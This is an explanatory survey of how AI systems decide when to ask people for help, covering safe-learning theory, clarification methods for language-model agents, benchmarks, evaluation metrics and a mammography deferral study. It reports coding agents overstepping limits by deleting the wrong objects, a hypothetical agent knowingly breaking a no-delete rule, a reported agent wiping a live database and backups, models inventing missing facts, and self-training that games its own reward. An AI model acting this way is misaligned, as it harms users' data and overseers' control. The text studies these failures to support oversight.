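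Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, any of whom will quit if the recommendations are clearly not to their taste. There were 531,441 possible mentors. At one point the leading models gave one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest. The true figure was 22%. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the mentor about 487 times on average, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

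The proven limits are much weaker than this. They restrict the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, which forces queries to become rarer but doesn't cap their number. If every possible travel agent starts with the same weight, the limit on this sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The safety guarantee is similarly loose. Even with two actions, a prior weight of one half on the true mentor, an α of 0.1 and only 1,000 steps, the bound on an event's probability drops below 1 only if the mentor's chance of causing it is less than about 1 in 10²¹⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and the prior a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. The simulation is better evidence that the rule can work, though its prior included a correct model of the mentor.

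Kosoy proves stronger results for a delegative agent, under stronger assumptions. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which pairs an environment with a mentor. In every pair the mentor must be "sane", meaning they never take an action that leads into a trap, and they take a best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks that the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis still in play, since any action a sane mentor might take is safe. If the check fails, the agent delegates the action to the mentor, much as a KWIK learner outputs ⊥ when its hypotheses disagree.

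In the trap example, the mentor would never choose *b* in the first environment or *a* in the second. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates. The mentor chooses *a*, which rules out the second environment, and the agent never has to ask again.

The mentor can be mediocre because the agent also learns from the environment, and its reward approaches the best possible. If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the bound on the number of delegations doubles and the bound on average regret halves. But both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, a factor of more than 31,000 for 1,000 hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues (2025) add that Kosoy allows only finitely many states, so an agent could ask about every state in a long enough run, whereas a real agent never meets exactly the same state twice.

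In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) separate the safety check from the agent. They consider a case in which several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. The safe choice is to use the highest probability of harm that any of the theories gives, because it is at least as high as the right theory's. A majority vote could underestimate the harm, because most of the theories may be wrong.

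Theories usually differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues look for one that is plausible and also predicts a high probability of harm. They multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and use the harm probability from the theory with the largest product.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
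| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 9% | 50% | 4.5% |
| C | 1% | 100% | 1% |

Here theory B has the largest product, so the estimate is 50%, although the average over all three theories is 6.4%. A system that rejects actions with more than a 10% chance of harm would reject this one using the 50% estimate but accept it using the average.

With i.i.d. data, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability. From then on, any theory with a larger product than the true theory must predict more harm, so the estimate can't be too low. If A is true, the estimate falls to 1% once the data have reduced the probability of B to below about 2% and that of C to below 1%. But if C is true, the present estimate of 50% is too low, and the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed to correct it. Bengio and colleagues also cover data that aren't i.i.d., and note that tighter bounds are generally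 less likely to hold.

The check doesn't involve a human, though a builder could send the rejected actions to one. It needs data that carry information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce such data to future work. If the prior omits the true theory, the posterior concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the data, and those may all predict that an untried action is harmless.

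## Getting language-model agents to ask people

An agent built on a language model starts from a written instruction, unlike the agents in the theory of asking for help, and that instruction may itself be incomplete. The model writes a command, the surrounding software (the *harness*) runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops. The user may be away for most of that time, so whenever the instruction leaves something open, the agent has to ask or guess.

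A task can leave open what the user meant, what the agent is allowed to do, or a fact such as which file contains a bug. The agent can often settle a question of fact by reading a file or running a test. But only the user can say for certain what they meant, and permission has to come from someone entitled to give it.

### One request, two changes

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a coding agent, "Remove the duplicate orders from the sales report." The database holds 1,000 orders, and 40 of them look like copies of others. The agent could make either of two changes.

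| Change | Orders in the report | Orders in the database | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the report skip the copies | 960 | 1,000 | Restore the old code |
| Delete the copies from the database | 960 | 960 | Restore a backup, if there is one |

A test that counts the orders in the report passes after either change, much as both tank rules fit the training pictures. The request also leaves a fact open, because some of the 40 may be customers who bought the same thing twice. The agent could check that against the payment records. It is also unclear whether the agent has permission to delete customer records at all.

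Doubt about the owner's meaning can be classed as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on whether the agent can ask. Suppose 70% of people who write this sentence want the first change and 30% want the second. A perfect model of people would give those same odds, and more training data wouldn't improve them, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But asking this owner one question would settle it, so the uncertainty is epistemic for an agent that can ask.

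A person's answer usually stays in the agent's context for the rest of the task and doesn't change the model's weights. Unless the harness stores the answer, the agent may have to ask the same question again in a later task.

### Signals that something is open

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own statement of how sure it is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that, with the right prompt, larger models state better-calibrated probabilities of being correct. It also cites several studies which found that confidence expressed in words is a limited guide and generalises poorly.

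A single number also combines different kinds of doubt. The shop's agent may give its code a 95% chance of running and still be unable to tell which change the owner wants. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes prompts that request two numbers. The first is the model's confidence in its chosen action. The second rates how ambiguous the request is, where 0 means that exactly one solution is correct and 0.5 means that the request leaves open a choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. The second number can reveal doubt about what the request means, but only if the model identifies the other reading.

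Another signal is variation in meaning across sampled answers. The builder asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced this measure in 2024 as *semantic entropy*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. These answers form three groups with an entropy of about 1.6 bits, whereas three wordings of the same date would form one group with an entropy of zero.

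This signal mainly detects missing facts. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same factual question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time has zero entropy, like an ensemble whose members all learned the same wrong rule. The signal can also miss doubt about what a request means. If the shop's agent drafts ten solutions and all of them make the report skip the copies, the entropy is zero, even though the owner may have wanted the copies deleted.

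To look for that kind of doubt, a builder can sample readings of the request instead of answers.

1. Have the model list several things the user might have meant and estimate how likely each one is.
2. Draft the action that each reading calls for.
3. If the actions are equivalent, carry one out.
4. If they differ, ask the question that best separates the readings.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) offers a measure for the last step, which values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. With odds of 70 to 30, the shop's agent has 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Asking whether to skip the copies or delete them removes all of it, while asking which font to use removes none. In the paper's example, the agent asks after a command has failed for lack of information. That would be too late for the shop, because the command to delete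 40 orders would succeed. The method also can't distinguish between readings that the model never lists, which is the realizability problem again.

### Prediction sets over plans

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Its method, KnowNo, has five steps.

1. Give the model a description of the scene, the instruction and some worked examples, and have it write four possible next steps, labelled A to D.
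2. Add option E, "an option not listed here".
3. Ask the model which option is right, and record the probability it gives to each letter.
4. Keep every option whose probability reaches a threshold, which the builder sets by the conformal procedure on 400 scenarios with known answers.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, show the remaining options to a person, who chooses one or stops the robot.

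The letters are there because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which would make long plans look unlikely.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the threshold is 20% and the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 35%, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the model gives them 85% and 10%, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot picks it up without asking.

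Ren and colleagues choose a stricter threshold in case the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance, which leaves at most a 1% chance of falling short of the target success rate. With 400 calibration scenarios, a builder who wants 85% success has to calibrate for about 89%.

If each step in a ten-step plan independently had a 95% chance that its set included the right option, all ten sets would include it only about 60% of the time. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step.

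In simulated and physical experiments, KnowNo reached the chosen success rate with 10% to 24% less human help than the comparison methods. The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios and that the person always chooses correctly. It covers any doubt about facts or meaning that spreads the model's probability over several options, but doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. It also counts all failures equally, so a 15% failure rate could consist of misplaced plastic bowls or of metal bowls in a running microwave.

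### Questions that have no answer

If a vet prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, nobody can work out a dog's dose without knowing its weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that lack a definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some questions leave out a necessary fact or don't make clear what the user wants. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems.

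A response counted as an abstention if it didn't answer directly, so asking for the dog's weight would count. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. This ranged from nearly all on a set of questions with no known answer to almost none on a set of medical cases. Increasing Meta's Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on the average share.

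*Reasoning models* are trained to write out their working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two of them abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even though they were more accurate on answerable problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Giving one of them, s1.1, up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) for its working instead of 512 made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

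The researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards a model only for verifiably correct answers. Results from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, give some support for this. Abstention generally improved during the earlier stages, though not on questions that lacked necessary facts, and then fell after the stage that used verifiable rewards.

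These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how often newer ones abstain. An automatic judge labelled the responses, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people checked. Comparing a reasoning model with its predecessor is more informative than any single score, because both come from the same original model.

### Coding agents with vague instructions

A user can ignore a wrong answer to a question, but a coding agent that guesses wrong may already have deleted something. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark built from 69 kinds of routine maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch of a project or undoing a release. Each task has one intended action and a fixed set of files and tools. Only the wording of the request varies, with four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of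 clarity about its target, and two levels of potential damage, giving 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all.

The agents could run commands without confirmation. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run, and recorded an overstep if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task needed. The table gives shares of all runs. In the runs it leaves out, the agent usually stopped after an analysis or a trial run, and rarely refused.

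| Harness and model | Acted safely | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

In their abstract, Ji and colleagues report that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but that range counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27% to 46%. DeepSeek-v4 nearly always acted, so it had both the most safe successes and the most runs that crossed a boundary, and a benchmark that counted only successes would rank it first.

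An unclear target reduced safety the most. Of the runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were safe when the request named a unique target, but only 8.6% were safe when it used a phrase that matched several objects, such as "the old one". Agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with an unclear target, compared with 70.9% with a unique one, and guessed which object the user meant from what they found nearby. They were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

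Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but not consistently more often as the intended action became less clear. As the action became vaguer, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, whereas a vague action gives it nothing definite to ask about. A dangerous setting doesn't leave any particular fact missing, so it doesn't prompt a question either.

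The harness also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its developer's own harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that this is because the developer's harness gives the model a dedicated tool for asking the user, but they didn't test this separately.

The overall percentages depend on the mix of prompts, and 30 of the 32 versions leave the action or the target less than fully specified. Haiku and Codex-mini are among their developers' smaller models. The benchmark classifies the agent's questions but doesn't answer them, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have used an answer correctly.

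Other benchmarks cover parts of this gap. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents in conversation with a simulated user, using programming problems known to be solvable. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) is about when in a long task an agent should ask. It also describes two related benchmarks. On the 285 underspecified tasks in LHAW, models differed widely in how they sought clarification. HiL-Bench penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask.

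### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess partly because developers judge them by tests that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model has to give 1,000 birthdays and knows none of them. If it guesses, it gets about three right and 997 wrong. If it says "I don't know" each time, it misleads nobody but scores zero, so it ranks below a model that guesses.

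"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose among models and training methods, so the scoring can favour models that guess, even if nobody wants them to.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with 0 for "I don't know". A model that has probability *p* of being right then expects to score

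$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − *t*. The difference is that the model knows the penalty before it answers.

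Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how ordinary accuracy scoring can discourage a useful change. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. This led all four to give fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

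They also compare two OpenAI models on the same questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the instructions stated how the test would score answers, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. The Tülu 3 results suggest that rewarding correct answers during training could have the same effect without a public leaderboard. Stated targets also help only when a request includes one. The shop's owner won't attach a penalty to the request about duplicate orders, so the agent has to work out for itself how bad a mistake would be.

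Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover uncertainty about what the user meant. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The answer may be correct for the question as worded, so it doesn't count as an error. They also acknowledge that the scheme treats all errors as equally serious. This makes it better suited to factual questions than to agents whose mistakes range from a badly named file to a deleted database.

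### Training models to ask

Telling a model to ask or abstain is simple but imprecise. In a 50-question test reported in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

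The training method CIGAsk separately rewards asking useful questions and recognizing when to ask. It measures a question's usefulness by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives the right answer. If the reply raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is 2 bits. If the agent asks "Can you tell me more?" and the reply leaves the probability at 20%, the gain is zero. A second reward or penalty depends on whether the query really was ambiguous, which discourages the model from asking about clear ones. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way did better than the strongest rival method on three sets of questions, although the rival used a larger model. The training data must include the right answers and labels for which queries are ambiguous, so for a coding request with two sensible readings, someone has to decide what the imaginary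 user wanted.

The rewards are hard to balance. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tested removing the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions. The model became best at refusing unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing, but it also refused many more answerable ones, and its accuracy on those fell sharply. Restoring the penalty brought the accuracy back but made the model somewhat worse at refusing unanswerable questions.

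*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trains language models without human labels. The model generates tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each one's feasibility eight times. The reward is the share of the eight judgments that agree with the majority. Over 30 rounds, accuracy on a test of whether a model's judgments were consistent rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for one small model and from 39.2% to 48.3% for another. On an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, rose by 7.0 and 6.1 percentage points.

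But agreement doesn't make a judgment right, and a model that judged every task feasible would earn the full reward. Kale and Dhami noticed a milder version of this problem, in which the models learned to invent trivially easy or needlessly complicated tasks because these produced agreement. They added filters to remove such tasks. The outside test suggests that some real improvement remained.

### What usage logs record

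*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examines how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, between late 2025 and early 2026. It reports that in 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude also asked more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to figures that Cosmic, a software company, gives from Anthropic's chart.

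Anthropic also had Claude classify why it had stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons were as follows.

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To obtain diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

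All three kinds of gap appear here. Test results are matters of fact, vague requests leave the meaning unclear, and requests for approval are about what the agent is allowed to do. Asking the user to choose between approaches could reflect real doubt about what the user prefers, or a habit of offering options.

An agent with some awareness of its own uncertainty would ask more often on harder tasks. However, Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the figures. Because of privacy rules, the researchers couldn't read the sessions to check Claude's classifications. The data also come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

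A more basic limitation is that logs of stops don't record the questions an agent should have asked but didn't. If the shop's agent deletes 40 orders without asking, the log shows a turn that finished normally. An agent that asked in 16% of turns could have asked in every case that needed it, or in none. To find the missed cases, someone has to know what the user wanted. Ji and colleagues knew this because they had set the tasks.

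### Unnoticed doubts and ignored limits

An agent might delete the orders because it never considered the other reading. A better signal of uncertainty, such as sampled readings, could lead it to ask. But an agent can also register uncertainty and act anyway. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning models' written reasoning in their evaluation, they found more expressions of uncertainty, but the final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain.

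In such cases, a harness could search the model's reasoning for signs of doubt and turn them into a question, but it would also raise false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning, their results became less precise, especially for s1.1, whose developers had trained it to pause and criticise itself.

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would give an agent no reason to ask when it knowingly exceeds its authorization. Suppose the shop's project notes forbid agents to delete customer records. An agent repeats the rule in its reasoning, decides that deleting the copies is the quickest way to finish, and deletes them. It has no doubt about the facts, the request or the rule, so its stated confidence is high, all its sampled plans are the same, and its prediction set contains one plan.

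The damage alone often doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company that provided a system for car-rental businesses. A coding agent was reportedly working on a test version of the system when it deleted the live database and its backups. They attribute this to an instruction that didn't confine the agent to the test version. The agent may have confused the two versions, or it may have recognised the live database and deleted it anyway. Investigators could repeat the task in a safe copy with the limit stated plainly. If the agent then stays within the limit, missing information is a likely explanation. If it still crosses the limit, clearer instructions and better uncertainty estimates won't be enough.

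For that case, the limit has to work without the agent's cooperation. Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system intercept destructive commands and block them or require confirmation from outside the agent. The shop's owner could more simply give the agent a read-only database login. This would prevent the deletion whether the agent had misread the request or ignored the rule.

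## Checking that the system asks at the right times

With ordinary training data, nobody can count the questions a system should have asked but didn't, because nobody has listed the rules that fit the data. A tester can instead create a known ambiguity by choosing two rules, removing from the training data every case where they disagree, and then checking whether the system asks when such a case comes up.

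### Planting an ambiguity

1. Choose two rules and record the answer that each gives to every case.
2. Remove every case on which the rules differ from the data used for training and for setting thresholds.
3. Train the system and fix its threshold for asking.
4. Test it on a mixture of the removed cases and cases on which the rules agree. Count the silent errors (wrong answers given without asking), the needed questions (about cases on which the rules differ) and the needless questions (about cases on which they agree).
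5. Mark the same answers again, with the other rule as the right one.
6. Put the removed cases back, train a second copy, and check that it no longer asks about them.
7. Repeat the test under distribution shift.
8. Repeat it with the right rule missing from the hypothesis class.
9. Repeat it with the people who will answer the questions, including at the busiest moment they are likely to face.

Cases left in the training data that separate the two rules can spoil the test by showing the system which rule is right. Lee and colleagues varied the number of such cases in their pictures that pair a handwritten digit with a car or a truck. When no training picture separated the digit from the vehicle, existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis was right more than 75% of the time. With enough separating pictures, the methods did about equally well. Earlier training on other pictures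 may also give a network a reason to favor one rule, even if the tester removed every separating case from the new data.

Marking the answers once under each rule shows which ones were lucky guesses. Suppose the test includes 100 sunny American tanks and the system asks about 60 of them. If it labels the other 40 "US", it makes no silent errors if tank type is the right rule, but 40 if brightness is. The training data fitted both rules equally well, so the system had no evidence for those 40 answers.

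The second copy is a control. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022) describes one for CoinRun, the video game in which agents learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of getting the coin. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to get it wherever it was in the test. If a system still asks after the separating cases are restored, something other than the planted ambiguity is causing its questions.

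An overall score is a poor substitute for these counts. *CoinRun* (2023) warns that a small advantage in the test, such as its ordinary agent's 3.63%, may mean only that the agent learned to avoid monsters and lava.

The questions an agent needs to ask are harder to define when it takes many steps, because help may be useful well before the step where the rules differ. Danesh and colleagues expect people to be bad at marking the right moments to ask, since people and AI agents represent a task differently. Instead of relying on people's marks, a tester can compare the agent with a policy trained on the test tasks and with one that asks just as often but at random times.

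### Changing the inputs and removing the right rule

The tester should try two kinds of shift. The first increases the share of cases where the two rules conflict, and should lead to more questions. The second changes something that matters to neither rule, such as the camera, and should lead to few questions. A system that asks about every picture from the new camera is detecting unfamiliarity instead of disagreement between the rules.

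How often a system asks for help can show whether its confidence responds to a change in its environment. Trinh and colleagues set their agent's thresholds using its confidence on training levels, so that a 20% threshold would make it ask on about 20% of training steps. On the test levels, where the coin had moved, the agent still asked on very close to the chosen percentage of steps. Its confidence had barely changed, even though moving the coin made it fail.

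The tester can remove the right rule from the learner's hypotheses by reducing each tank picture to its average brightness while still labeling it by type of tank. A learner that only compares its own hypotheses can't detect that the right rule is missing, so the tester measures how soon outside checks would find the problem. If 5% of confident answers are wrong, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks.

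### Risk and coverage

*Coverage* is the share of cases that a system answers itself. *Selective risk*, often just called risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it as

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the system's answer, ℓ is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it asks. The denominator is the coverage. A system can usually lower its risk by asking more often, so neither risk nor coverage is very informative alone.

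The *risk-coverage curve* shows the trade-off between how many cases the system handles without asking and how often it gets them wrong. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a simple way to draw it. The tester ranks *n* cases by the system's confidence, highest first, and plots a point after each one. After *i* cases, the coverage is *i*/*n* and the risk is the number of errors so far divided by *i*. A useful confidence score keeps the risk low until the coverage is high, while asking at random gives a flat line at the overall error rate.

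A builder normally needs only one point on the curve. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, reports the coverage at a target risk. The tester chooses the threshold on one set of cases, then uses a second set to measure the coverage and check that the risk is still within the target.

For comparing methods, researchers often use the area under the curve, which averages the risk over all levels of coverage. This gives very confident errors a great deal of influence. Among 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident one adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error on the 500th. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the silent errors by all the cases, including those that the system asks about. The ratio then falls to about two. If *a* is the system's accuracy when it answers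 everything, and *A* is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, the new area is

$$(1-A)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

When *a* is 90%, this is 0.05 for a random order and 0.005 for a perfect one. It can be read as the share of cases that end in a silent error, averaged over all levels of coverage.

Tied confidence scores can also distort the evaluation. Overconfident networks often give many cases a confidence of exactly 1, and no threshold can separate them. According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), one existing program put tied cases in an arbitrary order, which added noise to the curve. Another let the risk drop to zero beyond the last real threshold, which made methods with many ties look better than they were.

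### Two systems that ask equally often

Suppose two systems use the same brightness classifier on 1,000 pictures from the field, and each asks an analyst about 100 of them. A conflict picture is a clear picture that reverses the old pattern, such as one of an American tank in sunshine.

| Kind of picture | Number | Classifier's errors | System A asks about | System B asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
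| Clear, follows the old pattern | 850 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Hazy | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Conflict | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Each system answers 900 of 1,000 pictures and gets 50 wrong, so both have 90% coverage and 5.6% risk. Asking at random would leave the risk at 10%. Half of each system's questions prevent an error, so the two also tie on the number of useful questions. But system A misses every conflict picture, while system B misses only hazy ones.

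The difference becomes obvious if the next 1,000 pictures consist of 680 that follow the old pattern, 100 hazy ones and 220 conflict pictures. If both systems keep asking about the same kinds of picture at the same rates, system A still asks 100 questions and now makes 220 silent errors, a risk of 24.4%. System B asks 260 questions and makes 50 silent errors, a risk of 6.8%. An operator who watched only the number of questions might wrongly conclude that system B was doing worse.

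Checking average calibration wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Suppose system A had given each of its first 900 answers a confidence of 94.4%. It got 850 of them right, which is also 94.4%, so its calibration would have been perfect on average. But it was right on all of the clear pictures that followed the old pattern and on none of the conflict pictures. The tester has to check calibration separately for each kind of case, and someone has to think of those kinds first. A tester who plants an ambiguity knows one way to divide the cases in advance.

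### Testing the people too

The calculations so far leave out mistakes by the people who answer the system's questions, and the cases they receive are usually harder than average. Suppose the analyst labels 99% of clear pictures correctly but only 70% of hazy ones. On a random sample of the first 1,000 pictures, the analyst would be right about 96% of the time, or wrong on about four pictures per 100. But system A asks only about hazy pictures, so the analyst would get 30 per 100 wrong. With its silent errors included, system A would have 80 errors in all, compared with 51 for system B. A tester should therefore measure human accuracy on the cases that the system hands over. If people do worse on those cases than the system would, learning to defer is a better remedy than a lower threshold.

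A person can also give a dangerous answer to an easy question. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) mentions a case from the US National Transportation Safety Board in which a remote operator told a driverless taxi to pass a school bus with its warning lights flashing.

Reviewers can have high average accuracy even if they approve the system's suggestions without checking them. If two suggestions in 100 are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but catches no errors. To detect this, testers can insert cases with known answers, attach wrong suggestions to some of them, and count how many of the wrong suggestions reviewers approve. Spreading these cases over a full shift shows whether reviewers approve more wrong suggestions as they get tired. Having reviewers answer some cases before they see the system's suggestion shows how much the suggestion influences them.

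The tester also needs to measure how long the system waits for each answer. A radiologist can usually return to an uncertain scan an hour later, but a car at a junction can't wait that long. The test should record the average and longest waits, and what the system does while it waits.

### Mammograms that only the AI reads

In the Netherlands, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues of whether an AI model could read some of them alone. The model gives each exam a probability of cancer and an uncertainty estimate based on the entropy of its score for the most suspicious region. If the uncertainty is low, the model alone decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

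In a retrospective simulation, Verboom's team calculated what would have happened under the new rule in 41,469 exams of 15,522 women, carried out in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. They set the thresholds on half of the women and tested the thresholds on the other half.

| Result | Two radiologists | AI alone when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |
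| Women called back per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |

The uncertainty estimate identified harder cases. When its uncertainty was low, the model had a 96% chance of scoring a random exam with cancer above a random one without, compared with 87% when its uncertainty was high. Alone, it would have missed an invasive cancer in two of the exams, but its uncertainty was high enough to send both to radiologists. With uncertain exams referred this way, only one cancer that the screening programme had found would have been missed. The model rated that exam normal with low uncertainty, and the first of the two original radiologists had also seen nothing wrong.

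The radiologists had read these exams years earlier, as part of a full workload, so the simulation can't show how well they would read a pile that contained only the uncertain ones, or whether they would rely on the AI to have removed the easy cases. Radiologists had also found most of the known cancers (332, compared with 34 that appeared between screenings). A cancer that only the AI could have detected would therefore count as a false alarm unless it came to light later.

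The share of reading time saved may also be smaller than the share of exams removed. If an uncertain exam takes twice as long to read as a certain one, removing 38% of the exams saves only about 23% of the reading time. Verboom wants further research on this, ideally a prospective trial. She also told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably won't carry over directly to countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each exam.

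An earlier simulation used the cancer score alone. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* grouped 2,652 exams by an AI score from 1 to 10 and assumed that nobody would read those with low scores. Leaving out scores up to 5 cut the workload by 47% but also removed 7% of the exams with cancer. Leaving out scores up to 2 cut it by 17% and removed 1%. About a quarter of the 2,652 exams showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so the workload figures in particular may not apply there.

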